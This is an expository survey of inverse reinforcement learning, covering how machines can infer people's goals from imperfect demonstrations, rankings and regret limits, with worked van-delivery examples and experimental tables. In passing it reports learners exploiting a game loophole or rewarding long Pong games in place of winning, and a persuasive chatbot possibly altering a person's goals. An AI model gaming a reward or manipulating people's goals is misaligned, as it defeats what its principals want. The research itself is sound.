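The bound is consistent with the theorems about shaping because it applies only where shaping is already ruled out. Shaped rewards fit the behaviour exactly as well as the originals, so if the parameters allow any shaping, they can change in some direction without worsening the fit, and c is 0. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate raise related objections, pointing out that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, that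 a small error in the parameters can still reverse the ranking of policies, and that it is unclear when the condition on c holds.

Each experiment in the 2022 paper had a single unknown number to infer. In three grid tasks, it was the reward for reaching a goal, and the simulated demonstrators were either short-sighted or too confident that they would move in the direction they chose. In a game about landing a spacecraft, it was the position of the landing pad. The error in the inferred number grew gradually with the error in the model of the human.

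Ten people also played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them and used it as the demonstrator, then changed the learner's model of the demonstrator in stages from near-perfect play to this policy. The learner's estimate of the pad's position became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the final model was certain to be correct because it was the demonstrator's own policy, and the researchers could build it only because they already knew where each player was trying to land.

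### From the worst case to typical tasks

One bad candidate is enough to make a model fail Skalse and Abate's tests, even if the learner would almost never choose it. In the discounting example, many learners would favour small rewards over the extreme ones. Among the reward functions that fit at a discount factor of 0.94, the one with the smallest sum of squares gives about −2.0 for the road, 2.0 for the coin, 1.9 for the action at D, 9.1 for a delivery and −10.9 for a crash. At the correct factor of 0.95, the road is still better under this reward function, by 2.77 compared with 2.70 under the true one.

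Knowledge about the rewards can also remove the problem. For example, if only one move in a task carries a reward, the discount factor has no effect on which policies are optimal, so a mistake about it does no harm. More generally, if the true reward function has a 95% chance of belonging to some plausible set, and the learner searches only within that set, then a guarantee that holds throughout the set holds with at least 95% probability. The difficulty is choosing a set that leaves out the misleading candidates but keeps the true one.

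*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, assuming that a reward function close to the true one would explain the expert's behaviour. Under that assumption, the learned rewards work in new environments about as well as the expert's behaviour allows, apart from the usual error due to limited data. This result depends heavily on the assumption, which limits in advance how much damage the expert's mistakes can do. The analysis also excludes experts who never vary their choices.

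*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error in the rewards by the errors in estimating the demonstrator's policy and action values. The policy error can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The bound covers error from having too little data, but not error from a wrong model of how the person chooses. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the misspecification theorems as a reason to learn the link between behaviour and rewards from data instead of assuming it. That requires additional evidence, since behaviour alone generally isn't enough to distinguish a person's biases from their goals.

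### Which results apply to regret-based preferences

In the 2023 framework, the evidence can be anything we can calculate from a reward function, including a table of preference probabilities. Under the regret model, these probabilities depend on the rewards only through the optimal advantages. Neither shaping nor moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action changes those advantages. The theorems about wrong discount factors and dynamics therefore appear to cover regret-based labels too, although Skalse and Abate apply them only to demonstrations. If labellers instead judge by the change in expected return, only the theorem about discounting should apply, because their labels also reflect which outcome occurred.

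A wrong discount factor doesn't matter for single-step labels based on partial return, because the labeller's γ doesn't affect them. For regret-based labels, a wrong β is harmless if it is the same for every comparison.

Skalse and Abate proved their 2024 results about distance only for demonstrations, because they defined a model of the human as a function from rewards to policies. The results probably extend to regret-based labels, at least for unlimited comparisons of single steps. Such labels determine the regret of every action, up to the choice of β, and so do the choices of a Boltzmann demonstrator. Both kinds of evidence therefore rule out the same reward functions.

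A developer can avoid much of the danger by acting directly on the learned advantages in the task that people judged. Problems arise when the developer instead converts the labels into a reward function and uses it to plan with a different discount factor or in a different environment. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tested preference labels, so their more encouraging findings about approximate models are evidence only about demonstrations.

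## Learning goals from imperfect demonstrations

A learner watching a demonstrator has to decide how much of the behavior was intended. Any method for deciding this assumes something about the demonstrator's regret. Older methods assume that errors are random and that errors causing more regret are rarer.

### Random errors

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their learner assumes Boltzmann choice and updates the probability of each candidate reward function as it observes the demonstrator's actions. Suppose a delivery is initially equally likely to be worth 9 or 3. The road is better than the coin by 3 if the delivery is worth 9, and worse by 3 if it is worth 3. If a driver with β = 1 takes the road twice and the coin once, a value of 9 becomes about 20 times as probable as a value of 3, so one mistake does little to mislead the learner.

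Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2008, learns from a summary of the demonstrations. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe the standard version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how often the van takes each action. Many policies produce the same feature counts as the demonstrator, so the method picks the most random one. This is equivalent to finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable for a maximum-entropy agent. The learner computes the best policy for its current weights, raises the weight of any feature more common in the demonstrations than under that policy, and repeats until the counts match.

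Matching the counts also ties the learner to the demonstrators' performance. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, equal counts mean equal returns. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the learned policy earns exactly the demonstrators' average return if each supplies the same amount of data. With one driver who always delivers and another who always takes the coin, that average is 6.5.

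Instead of matching the driver's average, a developer can always choose the action that the learned rewards rank highest. If the driver takes the coin on 20% of trips and otherwise delivers, the learned rewards rank delivering higher, and always delivering earns 8 instead of the driver's average of 7.4. But if the driver takes the coin on 80% of trips, the learned rewards rank the coin higher, and always taking it earns 5, which is less than the driver's average of 5.6.

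### When a mistake looks like a goal

The Bayesian learner makes the same error. If the driver takes the coin on three trips out of four, a delivery value of 3 becomes about 400 times as probable as a value of 9. Both methods assign a high value to frequent behaviour, which is right only if the demonstrator's most frequent action is also the best one.

Beliaev and Pedarsani show the effect in a small grid with three rewarding corners. Their simulated demonstrators misjudged the rewards and went to one corner too often, and the maximum-entropy method gave that corner too high a reward.

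Their method, IRLEED, keeps track of who supplied each demonstration. It assumes that demonstrator i acts on the true reward plus a personal error ε_i, with a personal β_i for random mistakes, and it fits the shared reward and every ε_i and β_i together. Across many versions of the grid, the resulting policies did 30.3% better on average than those from the maximum-entropy method. In a spacecraft-landing game with noisy, biased demonstrators, IRLEED reached 1.28 times the best demonstrator's score, while the method it builds on reached 0.68 times.

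The separation is not guaranteed, because the data would also fit if the shared reward were zero and each person's "error" contained their whole goal. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large personal errors. In the grid, they also drew each demonstrator's errors independently around zero, so the errors tended to cancel. The shared estimate can still be right if one driver overvalues the coin by 4 and another undervalues it by 4. But if every driver overvalues it by 4, they behave just as they would if the coin were really worth 6.

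### Ranked demonstrations

Another way to avoid copying mistakes is to tell the learner which demonstrations are better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best, cuts clips from them, and assumes that a clip from a better demonstration is usually better. It then fits a reward function using the partial-return model and trains a policy on that reward function.

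A learner can use ranked demonstrations to do better than the best of them. If three clumsy robots cover one, two and three metres, and the one that goes farthest ranks highest, the learner may infer that going forward is good and train a robot to cover ten. This works only if the better behaviour resembles something in the ranking. If the ranking contains only a trip to collect a coin and a crash, the learner can't tell from it how good a delivery would be.

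*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a human ranking. Its method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrator and then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones. D-REX assumes that more noise means worse performance, so it ranks the trajectories by noise level and passes them to T-REX.

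They also prove when a learner is sure to beat its demonstrator. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, a sufficient condition is

demonstrator's regret > e + 2m/(1 − γ)

Regret is the whole policy's shortfall, m is the largest error in the learned reward of any state, and e measures how far the trained policy's feature counts are from the optimal policy's. A worse demonstrator is easier to beat, but the condition is hard to meet. At γ = 0.99, even an m of 0.01 requires a regret above 2.

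In both sets of experiments, the demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing programs. The table gives average scores for the best of three training runs.

| Atari game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
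| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX also beat the best demonstration by 77% on a simulated hopping robot and by 418% on a running one. These results were striking in 2019, when learners seldom did better than the people or programs they learned from. But the high Q*bert scores are poor evidence that the methods inferred the goal. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the game. T-REX found a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, although its learned reward function predicted true scores badly. In Pong, T-REX learned to reward long games, whether or not they led to a win.

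#### When the ranking is wrong

T-REX tolerates some errors in the ordering of demonstrations. On the hopping robot, it performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When people on Mechanical Turk compared the Atari demonstrations, the majority answer was right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these answers, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five games instead of seven.

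Those tests mostly involved scattered errors. D-REX can fail more systematically, even when its assumption about noise is true. Suppose the van's demonstrator always takes the coin, and the copied policy acts at random at R because it has no examples there. If a share ε of its actions are random, the average return is 5 − 3.5ε, so more noise does worsen performance. But the van delivers only on noisy trips. D-REX ranks those deliveries below the noise-free coin trips and learns a reward function that favours the coin, again treating the demonstrator's consistent mistake as the goal.

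Chen, Paleja and Gombolay objected in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. With three levels, D-REX's loss is lowest when the middle trajectory scores halfway between the other two. If the other two levels were 0% and 100%, a trajectory with 1% noise would therefore get the same score as one with 50%.

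SSRR first uses a standard method to learn a rough reward function from the demonstrations. It uses that function to estimate how performance falls as noise increases, and fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the estimates. It then learns a new reward function whose totals follow the curve.

| Simulated robot | Average demonstration | D-REX | SSRR | Correlation with true reward, D-REX | Correlation with true reward, SSRR |
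|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.023 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.621 | 0.970 |

SSRR also taught a real robot arm to return table-tennis balls 32% faster than in the five human demonstrations. However, SSRR can still learn a consistent mistake in the demonstrations through the rough reward function it starts with.

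Later work has questioned the use of noise. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that noise harms performance more at important moments, and that random actions produce only some of the ways to do a task badly. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that performance in complex tasks may not fall steadily as noise increases, and instead estimates each demonstrator's skill from the data.

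### Keeping every goal that fits

The methods described so far produce one reward function or a set of probabilities. Another approach keeps the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that fits the behaviour and the assumed level of competence.

For an optimal demonstrator, we can describe this set by rearranging the definition of action regret:

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ·(expected V of the next state) − regret(s,a)

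A reward function is feasible exactly when we can write it this way with a regret of 0 for every action the demonstrator takes and 0 or more for every other action. The numbers V(s) can be almost anything, because changing them is potential shaping. If a driver takes the road and delivers, we learn only that the coin's regret is at least 0. It could be 0.01 or 1,000.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, narrow the set by adding demonstrators who are worse than the optimal one by at most a known amount. They give the example of a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and trainees. If a second van driver always takes the coin, and we know this driver loses at most 3 per trip, the regret from taking the coin must be between 0 and 3.

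The second driver helps only by doing something the optimal driver doesn't, and helps more if the known limit on their average loss is small. Rare actions reveal less because their regret is averaged over all trips. If the second driver takes the coin on a tenth of trips, a limit of 3 allows the coin a regret of up to 30. Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating the smaller set never requires less data than estimating the original one, and can require much more if the weaker experts behave unpredictably. The extra constraints restrict the regrets but not V(s), so they can't be used to detect shaping.

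### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) drops the assumption that the expert is optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on regret, and a reward function is feasible if no demonstrator's regret under it exceeds their limit. (This is a different team from the one that developed RePO.)

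Each limit is a set of linear constraints. Once we know how often a demonstrator takes each action, their return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, and so is the return of any other policy. The limit requires that no policy beats the demonstrator by more than the declared amount. For a van driver who always takes the coin, with a limit of 3, the constraints are

(road + deliver) − (coin + action at D) ≤ 3

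(road + crash) − (coin + action at D) ≤ 3

The true rewards give 8 − 5 = 3 and −12 − 5 = −17, so they just satisfy both constraints. If we declare a limit of 1 instead, the true rewards violate the first constraint and we exclude them.

A larger task has too many policies to check one by one. Kim and colleagues instead look for a number v(s) for each state s such that, for every action a, v(s) is at least r(s,a) plus the discounted v of the next state. These numbers can't be lower than the optimal values, so it is enough to check that v at the start exceeds each demonstrator's return by no more than their limit. These conditions are linear, so standard software can solve them together.

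The constraints from different demonstrators intersect. Suppose the only unknown is what a delivery is worth.

| Demonstrator | Declared limit | What a delivery can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the coin | 3 | At most 9 |
| Always takes the coin | 1 | At most 7 |
| Takes the road, crashes on 10% of visits to R | 2 | Between 5.67 and 9 |

The road is the better route if a delivery is worth more than 6. We can't tell whether it is from the coin driver with a limit of 3 alone, because a delivery could still be worth nothing. Adding the driver who sometimes crashes nearly answers the question, even though neither driver is optimal. The lowest possible value is then 5.67, and at that value the road route earns only 0.33 less than the coin route.

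This limit covers only what a driver loses from the usual starting points. Poiani and colleagues require their limit to hold from every state, so it would have to be 20 for a driver who always takes the coin but would crash at R.

#### When another demonstrator helps

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. The shrinkage theorem gives a condition under which it must get smaller while keeping the true rewards. It assumes that the declared limits are correct, and that rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all combinations of state and action. The set shrinks if

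new demonstrator's limit < α / N

where N is the number of combinations that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time, counting later steps for less, that the new one spends outside them. To see why, consider a reward function that pays 1/N for every visited combination and nothing elsewhere. It makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, so it was feasible. The new demonstrator loses α/N under it, which exceeds their limit, so it drops out.

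With 50 visited combinations and a newcomer who spends 20% of their time elsewhere, the limit would have to be below 0.004 to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the set of feasible reward functions to shrink. The set shrinks exactly when some reward function in it would give the newcomer more regret than their limit allows.

#### Two guarantees

Kim and colleagues measure success by the largest regret that the truly optimal policy would have under any reward function left in the set. If that regret is 0, the policy is optimal under every remaining reward function. In the van example above, the largest regret was 0.33.

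Their first guarantee covers demonstrators who are nearly optimal, individually or on average. The largest regret is at most the distance between the demonstrators' behaviour and optimal behaviour, plus their limit. This distance is the sum of the differences in how often each action is taken in each state. We can use any weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour, so several people with different small faults may together come close to the optimum.

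The second guarantee doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator. Suppose the only unknown is now the reward for a crash, and a candidate reward function sets it to +20. The best trip would then earn 19, and the driver who always takes the coin would fall short by 14. That exceeds the driver's limit of 3, which rules out the candidate even though the driver never goes near R. The limit also rules out every other value above 9, the point beyond which crashing would beat delivering. It can rule out all of these values because it is tight, meaning that it equals the driver's actual loss. If we had declared a limit of 5 instead, a crash could be worth up to 11, and delivering could be up to 2 worse than crashing.

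The theorem generalises this. For every candidate under which the optimal policy's regret exceeds δ, there must be a demonstrator who meets two conditions for some reward function that makes the optimal policy optimal. The demonstrator's declared limit must be at most δ above their regret under that reward function, and the optimal policy's lead over them must be larger under the candidate than under that reward function. The demonstrator's regret under the candidate then exceeds their limit, so the candidate is ruled out. For any δ above 0, a finite number of well-chosen demonstrators is enough. But their faults have to differ in the right ways, because the coin driver can't rule out a delivery worth only 3, however tight the limit.

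#### Compared with likelihoods and rankings

Kim and colleagues also prove that the maximum-entropy and ranking methods can fail where theirs succeeds. For each method, they construct data for which the first guarantee's bound is as small as we like, but the optimal policy's regret under the method's learned rewards stays above a fixed amount.

The example used against maximum entropy has one demonstrator who nearly always takes the better of two actions and many who always take the worse one. The limit set for the second group is so loose that it excludes nothing, so their actions have no effect on the feasible set. The maximum-entropy method uses those actions and therefore ranks the worse action higher. This happens only if the method assigns these demonstrators a β above 0, and a developer who knew they might be useless could reasonably set it to 0.

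The ranking example has three actions. One demonstrator takes the best, two nearly always take the second best, and one takes the worst. The ranking contains only the comparisons with the worst demonstrator, and two of those three favour the second-best action, so the method gives that action all the reward. If we add the two missing comparisons, between the best demonstrator and each of the two who nearly always take the second best, the method gives all the reward to the best action. The theorem therefore shows that these methods can fail badly, but gives little evidence of how often they do.

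### Experiments with declared limits

The feasible set always contains useless reward functions, such as one that assigns the same reward to everything. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the function in the set that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a policy known to be bad.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts to help an agent reach a corner. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one shortcut, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, different from everyone else's. The table gives the optimal policy's regret under the learned rewards, averaged over 20 maps. Lower regret is better.

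| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different shortcut | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more interesting because no demonstrator was ever good. The feasible-set method combined their knowledge, while the maximum-entropy method hardly improved.

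The other experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and arithmetic questions that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The test measured how often the trained model gave a correct answer a higher score than one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method achieved 63.7% after learning from one demonstrator and 75.2% after learning from all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

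Both experiments set every limit at 0.1, whatever the demonstrator's skill, so they don't show how much accurate limits help. In the language-model experiment, the feasible-set method also had an advantage besides the limits, because its bad policy wrote "unknown" for every tool and the contrast with the demonstrators singled out the correct tool names. Kim and colleagues compared only the complete method with maximum entropy, so their results can't separate the effect of the limits from the effect of this contrast.

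### What a limit leaves open

A limit on regret narrows down the possible goals but doesn't identify the mistakes. Suppose a driver takes the coin on 20% of trips and delivers on the rest, with an average regret of at most 0.6 per trip. A delivery must then be worth between 5.25 and 9. If it is worth 8, the coin trips are mistakes, and the driver loses 2 on each. If it is worth 5.5, the deliveries are mistakes, and the driver loses 0.5 on each. The average regret is 0.4 in both cases, so we couldn't tell which trips were mistakes even if we knew the regret exactly.

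Frequency still matters, but differently than in the maximum-entropy method. A common action can still be a mistake, but its regret can't be very large. The limit allows a regret of up to 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the coin and only 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for the road.

### Where limits could come from

A developer can't calculate regret without knowing the true rewards, but can measure people's competence on tasks where the rewards are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites several studies that used such tasks to estimate how noisily people choose or what they wrongly believe. It also cites one that judged drivers' expertise by assuming that they wanted to avoid obstacles. Setting a limit on regret this way depends on the assumption that people are equally competent in the new task.

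A limit on regret must also be in the same units as the rewards, because "loses at most 3" means nothing until we fix their scale. A racing team could state its limits in seconds per lap, but if it knows that lap time is what matters, it already knows most of the reward function. A household robot's developer has no similar unit for measuring how badly a shirt is folded.

Comparisons between demonstrators may be easier to obtain. Kim and colleagues show that requiring one demonstrator to outperform another by at least a given amount is also a linear constraint, and an ordinary ranking is the case where that amount is 0. If the amount is above 0, the comparison rules out a reward function that gives everything the same reward.

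When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the learned policy's performance and how badly the constraints are violated. The first check requires an independent measure of success. The second may not reveal that a limit is too tight, because a reward function that assigns the same reward to everything satisfies every limit, even 0. When we declared a limit of 1 for the coin driver, many reward functions still fitted, including one with a delivery worth 7, but the true one did not.

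It is therefore safer to declare a limit that is too loose than one that is too tight. With a limit of 5 for the coin driver, a delivery could be worth up to 11, so the set of possible values is larger than necessary but still contains the true one.

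## Telling a person's goals from their mistakes

Suppose a driver with β = 1 takes the coin at J on 88.1% of trips, so the coin seems better to them than the road by 2. Perhaps a delivery is worth only 4 to this driver, making the road worth 3 and the coin 5. Perhaps a delivery is worth 9, but the driver wrongly believes it is worth 4. Or the driver may know that it is worth 9 but give everything after the first step only a sixth of its weight. The van should take the coin if a delivery is really worth 4, but the road if the driver is misinformed or short-sighted.

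The methods described so far choose between such explanations by assuming something about how the person errs, such as a value of β, a particular bias or a limit on regret. Choosing is much harder if we have to learn how the person errs from the same behaviour we use to infer their goal.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains a person's behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The planner is any rule for turning a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's biases, false beliefs and limitations. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching for longer adds nothing. Even so, for every possible reward function there is a planner that turns it into this policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function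 and always output the policy.

Suppose a driver always takes the coin, but would deliver if they ever reached R. All five explanations below predict this behaviour perfectly.

| Explanation | Road | Coin | Action at D | Deliver | Crash | What the driver chooses | Best policy under these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | −11 | Highest immediate reward | Road, then deliver |
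| Fully rational | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Highest immediate reward, which is also best in the long run | Coin |
| Fully anti-rational | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Lowest immediate reward | Road, then crash |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The same actions whatever the rewards | Any |
| Short-sighted, signs reversed | 1 | −2 | −3 | −9 | 11 | Lowest immediate reward | Road, then crash |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations degenerate, because anyone can construct them for any policy without learning anything about the person. The rational explanation gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, so a machine that adopts it can only copy them. The anti-rational one reverses both the rewards and the planner, and a machine that adopts it will crash the van. The earlier reward function, built from the logarithms of a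 policy's probabilities, is a noisy counterpart of the rational explanation. It also fits any policy perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rewards are right.

Potential shaping also makes rewards ambiguous, but much of that ambiguity goes away if we can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. More environments don't necessarily help us tell goals from mistakes, because an unknown planner may work differently in each one. The possible loss is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and others that for any policy a machine might follow, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

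### Why simplicity does not help

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation already contains a program for the person's policy, since we can run its planner on its reward function. A few more lines turn that policy into a degenerate explanation, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. So no explanation can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Reversing the signs of both the rewards and the planner also adds very little code, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

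These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right explanation has a one-letter name. "About equally" also allows for small differences in program length, which can matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. But there is no reason to expect the right explanation to be the shorter one, since an instruction to pick the lowest number is as short as an instruction to pick the highest.

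Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the size of every bias in every situation and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. The conjecture is plausible but unproved. The main problem remains even if it is false, because choosing by simplicity would still leave the right explanation roughly tied with one that recommends crashing.

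### Why better predictions do not help

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he considered the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants wide open.

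Christiano's reason is that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Researchers normally choose between models by how well they predict, but all five explanations of the van driver's behaviour predict it equally well. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He accepts that a simple error model can work in a narrow domain where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

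### What else could settle the question

The two arguments show that behaviour isn't enough to tell us what people want, even with a preference for simple explanations, but they don't show that we can't learn it. Armstrong and Mindermann say that we also need normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational, which we can't derive from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

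The driver who takes the coin on 88.1% of trips shows how weak such an assumption can be. Suppose we tell them truthfully that a delivery pays 9. If they had wrongly believed it paid 4, they will now take the road 95.3% of the time. If they knew the payment but it is worth only 4 to them, they will carry on as before. But the driver's response is just more behaviour, and we could also explain a change by saying that the announcement altered what the driver wants, as an advertisement might. To conclude that they had been mistaken, we have to assume that honest information corrects beliefs and leaves goals alone. Most people would accept this for a fact about payment, but it is less safe after a long conversation with a persuasive chatbot.

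The process that produced the behaviour is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand either goal could lead her to call his bet. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's confident manner. We would still have to know what the program's variables represent, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

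An observer can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who chooses repeatedly between options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40% of the time then appears to succeed 70% of the time, and the other options' apparent success rates rise in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as an unbiased user whose options really have those higher success rates. The observer can therefore do no better than guess which of the two users they are watching.

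Their test is to make one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with confirmation bias who already trusts the option explains away the failures and keeps choosing it. If the user is confident enough at the start, a long enough run of failures lets the observer identify the bias with as little error as they want. The test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. For instance, a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure will respond to the failures just as an unbiased user would.

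This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because Biechy and colleagues specify both kinds of user in advance and assume that both care only about success. We could try the test on real people, but we would have to deliberately give them bad results, and they may care about more than success. For example, someone who keeps going back to a bad restaurant may like the company.

### Listing the possible biases

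Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, specify some possible biases in advance, then infer a person's biases and goals together. Their planner allows for random errors, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

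A naive planner doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated one does. In one example, a naive walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If the naive walker's behaviour isn't just noise, they must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

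Allowing for time inconsistency can reverse the usual inference that people prefer what they choose most often. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people a walker who went to a doughnut shop twice and took the longer route to a café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, and 54% of the people thought so too. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this doesn't establish that most people would agree.

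In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation for the detours and lapses. Without that background, a further 71 people more often suggested that the walker had a false belief or simply preferred the place where they ended up. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation. Its inferences therefore seem somewhat similar to people's, but the experiments can't show that the model or the participants were right, because the walkers were fictional.

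Evans and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the person's errors come from a short list of causes. We could check parts of this assumption in a real person, for example by offering them payments on different dates or asking which shops they think are open. These tests can't show that the list is complete, and if the list leaves out the bias behind the person's errors, the inferred rewards may be badly wrong.

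### Inferring false beliefs

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people act almost optimally given what they believe their actions will do. They watch a person perform tasks with known rewards, find the beliefs that best explain the person's actions, and use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in a new task.

A single training task isn't enough to identify what a person believes their actions do. Someone who always heads for the same target could believe that every action leads straight to it. Tasks with different targets rule this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the possible beliefs, so that people could confuse one action's effect with another's but could not expect something impossible. In principle, their method can work without known rewards, but they found that the correct beliefs were then usually too difficult to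 learn.

The researchers tested the method on 12 people who played a game about landing a spacecraft. The players' inferred beliefs about the game's physics explained their actions better than the real physics did. The researchers then used these beliefs to help the players, by replacing each action with one that had the effect the player seemed to expect. They used only simulated users to test the inference of unknown rewards.

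Even when we know a person's rewards, we can't always tell why they err. At J, a driver who wrongly believes that the road leads to D behaves just like a completely myopic one, and we can't tell them apart by changing the payments. The labellers with these two faults also behaved alike earlier. Not knowing which fault a driver has doesn't affect what we can infer about the rewards at J, because either driver's choices reveal only the difference between the immediate rewards. But the two drivers might behave differently on other roads.

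We could ask people where they think a road goes to tell whether they took it by mistake, which makes false beliefs easier to check than many other causes of error. Beliefs can also be estimated from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that took the reward to be 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, this was enough to infer how players thought different serves would affect their chances of winning. Without a known reward, beliefs are as hard to determine as goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much of an agent's picture of the world can't be determined from its behaviour.

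### Learning how people plan

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the demonstrator's planner so that nobody had to list the possible biases. They trained a neural network to predict what a demonstrator would do, given a map and a reward function. Once the network imitated the demonstrator well, they could search for the rewards that would make the network produce the observed behaviour.

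"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. This assumption alone can't separate goals from mistakes, because someone who seeks rewards on every map behaves exactly like someone who avoids the opposite rewards. The paper therefore tests two additional assumptions. In one version, the learner knows the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 maps. In the other, it knows none of them, but its network starts out imitating an optimal planner, in the hope that it will settle on an explanation close to optimal planning.

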